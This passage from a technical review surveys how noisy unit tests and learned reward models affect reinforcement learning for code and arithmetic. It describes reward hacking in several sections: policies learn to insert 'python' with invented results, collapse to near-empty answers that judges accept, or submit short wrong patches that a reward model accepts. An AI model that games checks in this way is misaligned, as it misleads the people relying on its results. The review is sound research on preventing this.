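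Tolerance of random errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards for whole mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a standard test with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Errors that do little harm

Some errors may also be harmless because of which programs they affect. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that errors are random and study reward functions that always misjudge particular outputs. Their theory covers a simplified policy trained on one task with exact gradients.

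They find two kinds of error that are mostly benign. A wrong score below the policy's average reward does little harm, unless the output deserved the highest score, because the policy moves away from that output anyway. For example, it hardly matters if a reward model ranks one bad program above another when it scores both below average. This kind of error exists only for graded scores. A checker that simply accepts or rejects gives every false positive the top reward, and each of its false negatives lowers the score of a program that deserved the top reward.

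Errors on outputs that the policy almost never writes are also benign. For example, a reward model could badly misjudge programs in an obscure style without affecting a policy that doesn't use that style. But this guarantee weakens quickly, because the threshold below which an output's initial probability counts as low enough shrinks exponentially with training time.

An error can even help when the best output is rare and a mediocre one is common. Accurate rewards first draw the policy to the mediocre output, where it can stall for an arbitrarily long time because it produces few other outputs to compare. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best output earned 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy stayed stuck on the mediocre output. When they changed that output's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best one. The policy may not stall if the two outputs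 are similar, since learning one also helps with the other.

This matters for graded rewards for code, such as the share of tests passed. Shang and colleagues tested the idea on written instructions with two requirements each. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead Qwen3-1.7B to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that met both let it learn both. Partial rewards can work better, however, if the policy almost never meets every requirement at once.

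By the same reasoning, a false positive can do damage even if it never outscores correct code. A common wrong program with a middling score can hold the policy back just as a mediocre program can.

### What the random-error assumption leaves out

The formulas with J hold only if, within each task, all wrong programs have the same chance of being accepted and all correct programs have the same chance of being rejected. The proofs by El Mansouri and colleagues allow these rates to differ between tasks, in which case each task has its own J. If J is 0.6 on four fifths of the tasks and −0.4 on the remaining fifth, the average is 0.4, but the reward pushes the policy toward wrong programs on that fifth.

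Differences in error rate between programs for the same task are more serious. For example, a task might have six wrong approaches and a checker with an FPR of 50%. If the errors are random, each wrong approach passes half the time, and training shifts toward correct programs that pass more often. If the checker instead always accepts three of the approaches and always rejects the other three, the FPR is still 50%, but the three accepted approaches now receive at least as much reward as correct code, so the reward doesn't discourage them.

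Unit tests usually err in this second way, because the same program passes or fails every time. Zhang trained models from three families on weak test suites whose J was well above 0. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong programs should gradually disappear under these conditions. The share of false positives fell in one family but stayed flat in the other two, even when Zhang continued training for twice as long. The decline in those two may have been too slow to detect, but repeatable errors would also make false positives persist.

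Plesner and colleagues saw a sharper departure when they replaced the tests with LLM judges, which read the program and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, so false negatives were not the main difference between them. The researchers did only one training run with each judge and did not establish how the policy earned the higher rewards.

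## Errors the policy can repeat

A test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time, and a reward model always gives the same program the same score. Random errors average out over many samples, but a repeatable false positive rewards the wrong program each time the policy writes it, so training can make that program more common.

Suppose that 20% of a policy's programs for one task are correct, 10% contain a bug that the checker always misses, and 70% contain bugs that it always catches. The FPR is 10/80, or 12.5%, and the FNR is zero, so J is 0.875. If the errors were random, the policy would approach a perfect success rate. Because they are repeatable, the correct programs and the accepted wrong ones get the same advantage, +1.53 in a large group, and the rejected ones get −0.65. If both accepted kinds grow in proportion, the rejected programs disappear, leaving two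 correct programs for every wrong one. All rewards are then equal, so learning stops at a success rate of 67%.

The checker stayed the same, but its FPR rose from 12.5% to 100% because the only mistakes left were the ones it misses. Nobody could have predicted this rise from an FPR measured before training.

Only some repeatable errors do such damage. Gupta and Joshi call a repeatable false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger, the feature that sets off the error, often enough for training to reinforce it.

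### Triggers planted in arithmetic tasks

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested repeatable errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where software can check every answer exactly. They added faults to the checker. One version accepted any answer that contained the word "python", another accepted any answer that contained "Certainly", and a third accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. They trained two models for 500 steps with each checker, using 256 answers per step, then tested them on 500 new questions.

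| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B, correct after training | OLMo3-7B, correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

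Before training, the two models got 20.6% and 16.2% of the sums right. Over 500 steps, training with random errors left accuracy up to 13.5 points lower than training without them, but most repeatable false positives did far more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, and both models stopped improving.

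The models could write "Certainly" and "python" equally easily, but they lost the ability to add only when "python" earned the reward. Answers that began with "Certainly!" still worked through the sum as usual, while answers with "python" contained code followed by an invented result, since nothing ran the code. At the start of training, an honest attempt earned the reward about one time in five and an answer with "python" earned it every time, so the models shifted to writing code and stopped doing the arithmetic. Policies trained against LLM judges have similarly collapsed to near-empty answers that the judge accepts.

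### Which triggers do the most damage

Egashira and colleagues measure whether a trigger goes with good or bad answers by its conditional advantage. They calculate each answer's advantage from the true labels, then average over the answers that contain the trigger:

$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers that contain the trigger, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are their advantages under a perfect checker. In a group of four with one correct answer, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A phrase found in the correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a phrase found only in a wrong answer has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

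They then chose 51 three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers, and trained one model for each, with a checker that accepted every answer containing the phrase. These are four of them:

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
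| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions and never answering. "Let me verify" was just as strongly associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer and disappeared as the model learned to add. The two phrases associated with correct answers both became more common and impaired the model's learning. Even a rare phrase associated with correct answers can spread, because the model learns it while learning to write those answers. Once most answers contain the phrase, they all earn the reward.

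Gupta and Joshi summarize the result as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the starting frequency. Both quantities matter, but their product doesn't rank the damage in these four runs. "Let me verify" has a product of −0.8% and did almost no harm, while "add the first" has a product of +1.1% and ended about 17 points lower. The two quantities are more informative separately. A negative conditional advantage creates a risk of collapse if the trigger is common at the start, while a positive one creates a risk of a plateau even if the trigger is fairly rare.

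Both quantities depend on the policy as well as the checker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python", so that fault had no effect on it. But it collapsed at most settings of the fault that accepts nearly correct answers, which had only held back the other two models. It could already produce such answers, so exact ones would have earned it little extra reward.

The starting FPR was a poor predictor of the outcome. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, keeping only those on one side of the right answer, the starting FPR fell but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. Without errors on the other side to balance them, the remaining errors may have taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

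A trigger also has to earn the reward reliably to make training collapse completely. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly, but neither model collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. A wrong answer with the 50% trigger earns 0.5 on average, so solving the sums earns more reward once the policy gets more than half of them right.

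Repeatable false negatives were much less harmful, because the models could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so the false negative rate started near 100%. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned addition, but later than usual.

The main results held across three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and in OLMo3-32B. But they all come from one kind of arithmetic problem and from triggers the researchers chose. They show that a single repeatable error can ruin training, but not how often real code checkers contain one.

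### Correct rewards on some of the steps

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the exact checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For errors that had caused a collapse, using the exact checker occasionally only slowed the decline, but using it on every second step prevented the decline.

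Most of these models kept using the trigger but also reasoned correctly. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the steps it scored produced equal rewards and no update, and the models learned only from the steps scored by the exact checker. The measured FPR still rose to 100%, although the models now got most sums right. A high FPR late in training therefore means little without the number of wrong answers.

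### Weak tests on short programs

In code, a gap in a test suite is a natural source of repeatable false positives. Zhang studied the effect of such gaps in a preregistered comparison published in July 2026. Both arms trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five runs each. They differed only in the tests used for the reward, which were MBPP's original tests in one arm and only the extra tests from EvalPlus in the other.

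The arm with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. Zhang then scored both arms with extra tests on 292 held-out tasks, where the policies trained on the original tests were 0.20 points behind (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). This was within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set before training as the largest acceptable loss. The extra reward came from the weak tests' more lenient marking and did not reflect any measurable difference in ability.

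The result is less reassuring because neither arm learned much. Both improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. The data can't quite exclude a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of that gain.

The weak tests also rewarded fewer wrong programs than the test results suggest. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, but Zhang's audit found only about 48% of those truly wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%), or about 7% of all rewarded programs. The other failures came from time limits or from faults in the extra tests, which sometimes used inputs that the task didn't allow or required an arbitrary convention. The first version of the audit had put the truly wrong share of the failures at 69%, and it fell as Zhang identified more of these faults. When the comparison was repeated with two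 other model families, the shares among audited programs were 45% and 63%, though Zhang had checked the family with 63% less thoroughly.

Training didn't seem to teach the policy new ways to exploit the weak tests. Zhang concludes that the tests instead selected errors the policy already made. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the untrained models' accepted wrong programs gave the error's characteristic output at least as often as the trained models' did. The share of false positives among rewarded programs also did not grow.

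However, errors can do harm even when the share of accepted programs that are wrong stays flat. In the example at the start of this section, that share is a third at both the beginning and the end of training, but the policy gets stuck at 67%. The held-out comparison is better evidence that the damage was small.

Zhang also looked separately at the 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were weak. The policies trained on the original tests were 1.6 points behind on these, as one would expect if the errors had spread. But in the second model family they were 1.4 points ahead, so the data show no consistent harm on these tasks.

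### A sudden drop on contest problems

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a much worse outcome in *AceReason-Nemotron*. They had collected 8,520 contest problems with strong tests to train reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In one experiment they mixed in problems with weak tests, including some from the training data of DeepCoder, an earlier coding model. Accuracy on the evaluation set suddenly dropped midway through training.

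Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to ignore edge cases or to write brute-force solutions that are too slow, since the weak tests accepted both. The evaluation tests rejected these programs. This explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the rewarded programs to confirm it.

In a second experiment, they added problems whose tests either rejected the official solution or could not be verified. Accuracy leveled off early and stayed below that of the clean run. They suggest that the model stopped using correct algorithms because the faulty tests rejected them, and could no longer find those algorithms for other problems that required them.

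Both experiments added new problems along with the faulty tests, so either could have caused the change. The new problems might have been too easy, badly worded or unlike the evaluation set. Training the same model on the same problems with corrected tests would show whether the faulty tests were responsible. Unstable training can also cause a sudden drop, and repeated runs would show whether the drop recurs.

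Other work on contest problems is consistent with this. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with either newly generated tests or a dataset's original ones, and the new tests gave better results on LiveCodeBench. But the two arms also used different software to run the programs, and the 3,000 problems for each were selected separately. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning produced better models when the tests were better at catching subtle bugs.

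### Wrong rewards in repository tasks

The SWE-Gym study by Zhang and colleagues, from November 2026, covers both kinds of error in repository tasks. In its audit, false negatives were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. Of the tasks that the untrained model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

The mislabeled tasks that the model never solved had almost no effect on training, because nearly all their rewards were zero. GRPO learns only from groups with unequal rewards, and these tasks supplied only 0.9% of them. The mislabeled tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5%.

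One of these required the agent to make the pandas library warn users about an outdated way of passing data, but didn't specify the wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence from the project's own fix. In one group of eight patches, all added a warning, and the two that passed had reproduced that sentence. Four others failed only because their wording differed. The reward therefore favored patches that happened to match the original text over equally good ones.

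Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on several sets of 512 tasks, three times each. The table gives the share of held-out tasks solved.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited for false negatives | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with new tests against false positives | 62.6% | 57.3% |

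Training on tasks audited for false negatives raised the scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points over training on the original tasks. Replacing the never-solved tasks with ones the model sometimes solved brought no comparable gain, because it left in place the errors the policy was learning from. The difference between the audited and original tasks appeared late in training. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the policy trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the policy trained on the audited tasks scored 53.0% at step 80.

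The two groups of runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when gains were averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the original ones. Part of the gain may come from the tasks the audit added, including hard ones that a correct fix can pass, since the two sets shared only 314 tasks.

False positives were also common. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, 26.1% broke something that had worked before, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed each case by running a script that exposed the fault. They then added tests to 143 of the 512 audited tasks, and these tests caught about a quarter of the false positives. With the new tests, the reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points, but it fell by about as much when the tests were applied afterwards to patches from the policy trained without them. The policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4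 and 1.8 points more often in the two runs compared, so its behavior had hardly changed.

The held-out scores did not change detectably either, but they could not have shown a drop in false positives. Both benchmarks' tests accept some wrong patches, so a policy that stopped breaking untested features would not score higher for it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Arctic-SWE*, 2026) did see a benefit from stronger tests. They had an LLM agent write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 repository tasks, and in 5,351 of those tasks at least one wrong patch passed the tests. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. The policy trained with strengthened tests did better on held-out tasks, even though it appeared to master fewer of its training tasks.

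This comparison used only tasks with known gaps and changed the tests on every task, rather than on about a quarter of them. Each arm was run only once, so chance could account for some of the difference. If all the patches in a group pass weak tests, GRPO learns nothing from that group. Stronger tests may reject some of those patches and give GRPO something to learn from, so the gain could reflect more usable groups as well as fewer rewarded mistakes.

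### Why the outcomes differ

The clearest difference between the arithmetic and MBPP results is whether one trick works on every task. In the arithmetic runs, the word "python" earned a reward on every question, so what the policy learned about it on one sum helped on the next. A gap in an MBPP test suite can be exploited only on that task. Zhang's totals imply about 6,400 programs per run, in groups of eight, so the policy met each task only about three times and had little chance to learn an error that is rewarded on that task alone. On the task with the most wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the policy had not settled on a single text, though the programs could still share a mistake.

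Weak tests, by contrast, can reward ignoring edge cases on many tasks. If Chen and colleagues are right about why their accuracy dropped, the policy had learned a habit of this kind, one that was rewarded across tasks. However, MBPP's original tests can also reward ignoring edge cases, and Zhang did not see that habit spread.

Training length may be part of the explanation. The models in the arithmetic experiment needed about 50 steps, or 12,800 answers, to exploit the near-miss error fully, twice as many answers as in an entire 400-step MBPP run. Zhang's 800-step runs showed no growth in false positives either, but the test was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of the two model families. For the other, it would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

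The effect of model size is harder to assess, because the studies also differ in tasks and training methods. The MBPP models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, while the models that showed clearer effects from test quality had 4 to 14 billion. But Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern of plateaus and collapses in models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, so small models can exploit an error if they can produce output that triggers it.

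A false positive does most harm when the policy has no correct program to learn from. On MBPP tasks where every accepted program in Zhang's initial sample had failed the extra tests, only 14.9% of the groups with unequal rewards contained a program that passed them. On tasks with no known gap, the figure was 98.8%. Contest and repository tasks are harder than MBPP, so groups without a correct program are probably more common there.

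Difficulty also helps explain why false negatives were mild in arithmetic and harmful in repositories. A model that loses its reward for writing English can try another language, but a coding agent can't deduce the exact wording of a warning or the name of a private method that the issue never mentions. If the tests reject even the official solution, as in some of Chen and colleagues' added problems, a correct program may be unable to pass.

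### What carries over to reward models

A learned reward model's false positives probably resemble the planted triggers more than the gaps in MBPP's tests. The model scores every task with the same network, so if it overrates long or heavily commented programs, it may do so on thousands of tasks. The policy can then learn the feature once and use it on all of them. Zhang's finding that gaps in separate test suites did little harm is therefore weak evidence that a reward model's false positives are safe, even if both checkers have the same FPR.

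The results on conditional advantage should also carry over to code. A feature that usually accompanies good code, such as careful comments, can look harmless because rewarding it agrees with the true labels early in training. In the arithmetic experiment, such triggers spread along with correct answers and then held the policy back. But a preference for comments is unlikely to guarantee acceptance as "python" did. If the developer converts the scores to accept-or-reject decisions, a feature that only sometimes gets a wrong program accepted may do no more harm than the triggers that worked half the time.

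Raw scores remove some of that protection. If comments add one point to any program's score and correctness adds three, a correct program without comments still beats a wrong one with them, and the policy can learn both to write correct code and to add comments. But on a hard task where all eight programs are wrong, training may reinforce the ones with comments.

After the policy has found the trigger, an accept-or-reject reward limits further damage because training stalls once every program passes. Raw scores, however, are almost never exactly equal, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so even tiny differences between eight high-scoring programs produce advantages of the usual size. The policy can keep learning to raise its score long after its programs have stopped getting better.

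## Training on learned code reward models: what the experiments show

DeepSeek trained a reward model on test results and used its scores in reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (2024). For DeepSeek-R1 (2025), it avoided neural reward models because it feared the policy would exploit them. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* describes a 2024 method that used learned scores for intermediate steps only to supplement a reward from unit tests. Zhu and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that nobody had yet shown that training on a reward model works better than training on test results.

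The most detailed comparisons with tests come from SWE-RM (December 2025), built for repository tasks, and CodeScaler (February 2026), built for contest problems.

### How SWE-RM learned to score patches

SWE-RM started as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion for each token. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 records of coding agents running on two Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4, of which about 100,000 were usable. They counted a record as correct if the final patch passed the tests that fail before the real fix and pass after it. They dropped tasks that no agent had solved, since the tests for those tasks were often too strict.

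Gains in best-of-N selection levelled off at about 25,000 training records, but calibration kept improving well beyond that. A model trained on 500 records had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of a model trained on 100,000.

The mix of correct and wrong records also affected calibration more than ranking. With two correct records for every wrong one, the AUC was 0.805 and the calibration error 0.080. With eight wrong records for every correct one, the AUC fell only to 0.778, but the calibration error rose to 0.349.

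An agent's record can be tens of thousands of tokens long. A reward model limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the records, so SWE-RM accepts up to 256,000.

### Equal at selection, unequal in training

The two reward models that did equally well at best-of-N selection but not in reinforcement learning were early, smaller-scale versions of SWE-RM. Shum and colleagues trained each on 20,000 records and call them verifier A and verifier B. The policy improved steadily with A as the reward, but with B, its training became unstable and eventually collapsed.

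Verifier A had a higher AUC and better calibration than verifier B. On eight randomly chosen tasks, with 32 attempts each, A gave most correct patches high scores and most wrong ones low scores. B often gave low scores to correct patches (false negatives) and high scores to wrong ones (false positives).

Verifiers A and B differ in both AUC and calibration, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters. Their training data also differed. Verifier A was trained on records by several models on several task collections, with two correct records for every wrong one, while B was trained only on Claude's records on one collection, with four wrong records for every correct one. The policy was a Qwen model, so B may have failed because its training data included no patches like the policy's. Shum and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance may also have contributed to the collapse.

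A simple experiment could separate the effects of AUC and calibration. Passing B's scores through a fixed increasing function could correct their calibration without changing their order, so the AUC would stay the same. If training still collapsed, poor calibration would not be the cause. Another test would be to compare policies trained with two of the reward models from different data mixes, which had AUCs of 0.782 and 0.778 but calibration errors of 0.132 and 0.349. Shum and colleagues do not report training a policy on either.

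### Adding the score to the test result

The main training experiment compared four rewards: test results alone, SWE-RM's score alone, a hybrid of the two, and the score of a poorly calibrated reward model. With $s$ for SWE-RM's score, which lies between 0 and 1, the hybrid reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if they fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent did not finish} \end{cases}$$

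A patch that passes the tests therefore never gets a lower reward than one that fails. The reward model changes only the relative rewards of patches with the same test result. The invented group of four patches below shows how this affects their advantages.

| Tests | Score | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, score only | Advantage, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.36 |
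| Pass | 0.2 | +1.00 | −0.86 | +0.27 |
| Fail | 0.9 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.19 |
| Fail | 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.13 | −1.43 |

If the tests are right, the third patch is a false positive of the reward model. Its advantage is as large as the best patch's when the score is the only reward, but slightly negative under the hybrid. If the tests wrongly reject the patch, the hybrid penalizes it less than the tests alone would. The hybrid doesn't protect against false positives when every patch in a group fails, because the scores alone then determine which wrong patches become more likely.

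Shum and colleagues trained a Qwen3-30B-A3B policy with 16 attempts per task and no KL penalty. The policy reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified when trained with the hybrid reward and 51.8% when trained with tests alone. Training with the score alone led to faster progress early on but weaker results later. The table gives success rates on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
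|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM's score only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated score only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The hybrid's lead on SWE-bench Verified is 15 of 500 tasks, which could be partly luck, but the hybrid also came first on all four other benchmarks. On those four, training on SWE-RM's score alone worked about as well as training on tests. The tests in this comparison covered only the reported issue, so a patch could break something else and still earn the full reward. A stricter test suite might have been harder to match.

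The poorly calibrated model was a third one, separate from verifier B, and was trained on only 5,000 records, all from Claude. Shum and colleagues say that it matched SWE-RM at best-of-N selection but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. Its poor result therefore can't be attributed to calibration alone either.

Another hybrid, described in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also keeps failing attempts ranked below passing ones. The policy compares only those of its own attempts at a task that got the same test result, and the comparisons add a small extra reward that can't change that ranking. This improved Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B agents on two benchmarks without a separate reward model.

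### CodeScaler and two older reward models

Zhu and colleagues tried to replace tests entirely with a learned reward model, CodeScaler, which they made by further training Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (SkyworkRM). They used CodeScaler to train two policies on DeepCoder's 24,000 contest problems, which have carefully checked tests. For comparison, they trained the same policies separately with the tests, with SkyworkRM, and with AceCodeRM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model made for code.

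The scores below are averages over LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and Codeforces. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight programs per problem and calculated the share that passed the benchmark's tests.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| SkyworkRM | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

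CodeScaler's average lead over tests is only 1.55 points for the 8B policy. It comes mainly from CodeContests and Codeforces, and the two were level on MBPP. The paper reports no repeated runs for these averages, so the difference could be noise. The 4.23-point lead for the 14B policy is more convincing. Zhu and colleagues credit CodeScaler's graded scores for the lead.

CodeScaler also had an advantage on these DeepCoder problems because it was trained on correct and wrong solutions to many of them, generated by an 8B policy. It still beat tests by 0.64 to 2.18 points on problems from two other collections, KodCode and rStarCoder, but the tests there were generated automatically and are less thorough, which makes them easier to beat.

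SkyworkRM and AceCodeRM fell furthest short of tests on Codeforces, the hardest benchmark. On MBPP, the 8B policy improved 41% as much with SkyworkRM as with tests, and 72% as much with AceCodeRM. On Codeforces, the figures were 24% and 40%. This fits the theory that false positives do more harm on hard tasks, although the reward models may simply make more errors on those tasks.

### When the task set grew

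Zhu and colleagues then added 20,000 generated problems that had no tests. With CodeScaler, the 8B policy's average rose to 39.60, about one point higher than when it trained on DeepCoder alone.

In the SkyworkRM run, the policy's responses became extremely long and the reward fell rapidly, so Zhu and colleagues report the best result from before this collapse, 30.98. Exploiting false positives would normally raise the reward, so the collapse looks more like unstable training than successful exploitation. The AceCodeRM run did not collapse, but the policy got steadily worse and ended at 32.43. False positives could have caused that decline, but the paper doesn't report whether the rewards kept rising or what the high-scoring programs looked like.

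CodeScaler showed no such decline. When Zhu and colleagues extended one of its DeepCoder runs from 250 to 650 steps, both the reward and the share of correct programs kept rising. They used a KL penalty throughout, which they found made training on a reward model more stable.

### Checking syntax before scoring

A test suite rejects code that doesn't parse, but a reward model may give a high score to a program with a missing bracket. Zhu and colleagues therefore check each response before CodeScaler scores it:

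1. The response must contain exactly one code block.
2. The code in that block must parse as valid Python.
3. A response that fails either check gets a reward of 0.
4. A response that passes both gets $\ln(1 + e^z)$, where $z$ is the reward model's raw score.

The formula in the last step always gives a positive result, so valid code always gets a higher reward than invalid code, even if its raw score is negative. The formula barely changes high scores but brings low ones closer together. Raw scores of 4 and 7 become 4.02 and 7.00, while −5 and −2 become 0.01 and 0.13. Differences between poor programs therefore matter less when a group also contains good ones.

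Early in training, 30% to 37% of responses were invalid. By step 250, the share had fallen to about 7% for the 8B policy and 1.3% for the 14B policy.

When Zhu and colleagues added the checks and the formula to SkyworkRM, the 8B policy's average rose from 29.33 to 32.0. Replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler raised it by another 6.6 points. The main comparison uses the SkyworkRM run without the checks, so about 30% of the gap it reports between SkyworkRM and CodeScaler is unrelated to how well either model judges valid code. Zhu and colleagues did not train a policy on CodeScaler without the checks, so their experiments don't show how much CodeScaler depends on them.

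Static checks can even serve as the whole reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five reward functions on four language models, and a reward based on static checking improved three of them. A policy's improvement under a reward model is therefore weak evidence that the reward model can distinguish correct algorithms from wrong ones, since some of the gain may come from the policy learning to write valid code.

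### Better and worse labels

Reward models trained on better data produced better policies. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version of CodeScaler on programs written for KodCode's problems, whose tests a language model had generated. They then used each version to train the same 8B policy on rStarCoder's problems.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler, trained on DeepCoder programs | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |
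| CodeScaler, trained on KodCode programs | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |

The KodCode version did worse than rStarCoder's own tests on the two contest benchmarks. Bad labels are a likely reason, but KodCode's problems also differ from DeepCoder's, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

The comparison between the strict labelling rule and the looser 70% rule is better controlled, because both versions of CodeScaler learned from DeepCoder programs, but its result is less clear. The looser rule lowered the policy's average score by only 0.6 points, and the average would have risen without MBPP, where the score fell by 4.8 points. The looser rule raised scores by 1.1 points on CodeContests and 1.8 points on Codeforces. Nearly correct programs may be useful examples on hard problems, where fully correct ones are rare.

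### A weak reward model without a collapse

Later experiments with other reward models suggest that a low AUC doesn't always lead to collapse. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model for repository tasks. Before scoring a patch, the model writes two to four questions about the issue, such as where the fix should take effect, and sends agents to search the repository for answers. It then compares the patch with these answers and with the reference fix, which SWE-RM isn't given.

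Zeng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy for 50 steps with rewards from Dockerless, from tests, or from an older reward model, the DeepSWE Verifier. The table also gives each reward model's AUC on patches for SWE-bench Verified.

| Reward | AUC | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
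| DeepSWE Verifier | 0.667 | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Tests | | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Training with the weaker reward model did not measurably improve the policy, but it did little harm. Training with Dockerless produced most of the improvement that training with tests did, although the policy trained with tests also had a full environment in which it could run the project's code. All the differences are small, and 50 steps may be too few for a collapse to occur.

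The same reward model's AUC can also vary between papers. Shum and colleagues measured the DeepSWE Verifier's AUC at 0.73 to 0.76, depending on which agent wrote the patches. A developer can't safely compare AUCs from different papers.

### A collapse caused by accepted wrong patches

In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a reward model's false positives can ruin training on code. Their reward model reads the patch, the reference fix and the tests, predicts the test results, and then accepts or rejects the patch. They trained one version to reason step by step before predicting and another to answer directly.

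With the reasoning version of the reward model, a 32-billion-parameter policy improved from 52.0% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and a 4-billion-parameter policy improved from 25.6% to 30.0%. With the version that answered directly, the policy's attempts suddenly became much shorter after step 20 because it had learned to submit short, wrong patches that the reward model accepted.

Sun and colleagues' published figures imply the reasoning version's error rates. Its accuracy was 75.4%, it accepted 77.0% of the correct patches, and 77.9% of the patches it accepted were correct. These figures imply that about 55% of the test patches were correct. Out of 1,000 patches, it would then accept 422 of 548 correct ones and 120 of 452 wrong ones. The FNR is therefore 23%, and the policy improved despite an FPR of 27%.

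When Sun and colleagues trained both versions on 4,000 examples, the version that answered directly was 57.8% accurate and the reasoning version was 71.2% accurate. If the test patches were the same, accepting every patch would have scored about 55%. Training a policy with a checker that weak does little to favor correct patches, and short wrong ones are easier to write.

### What offline metrics predicted

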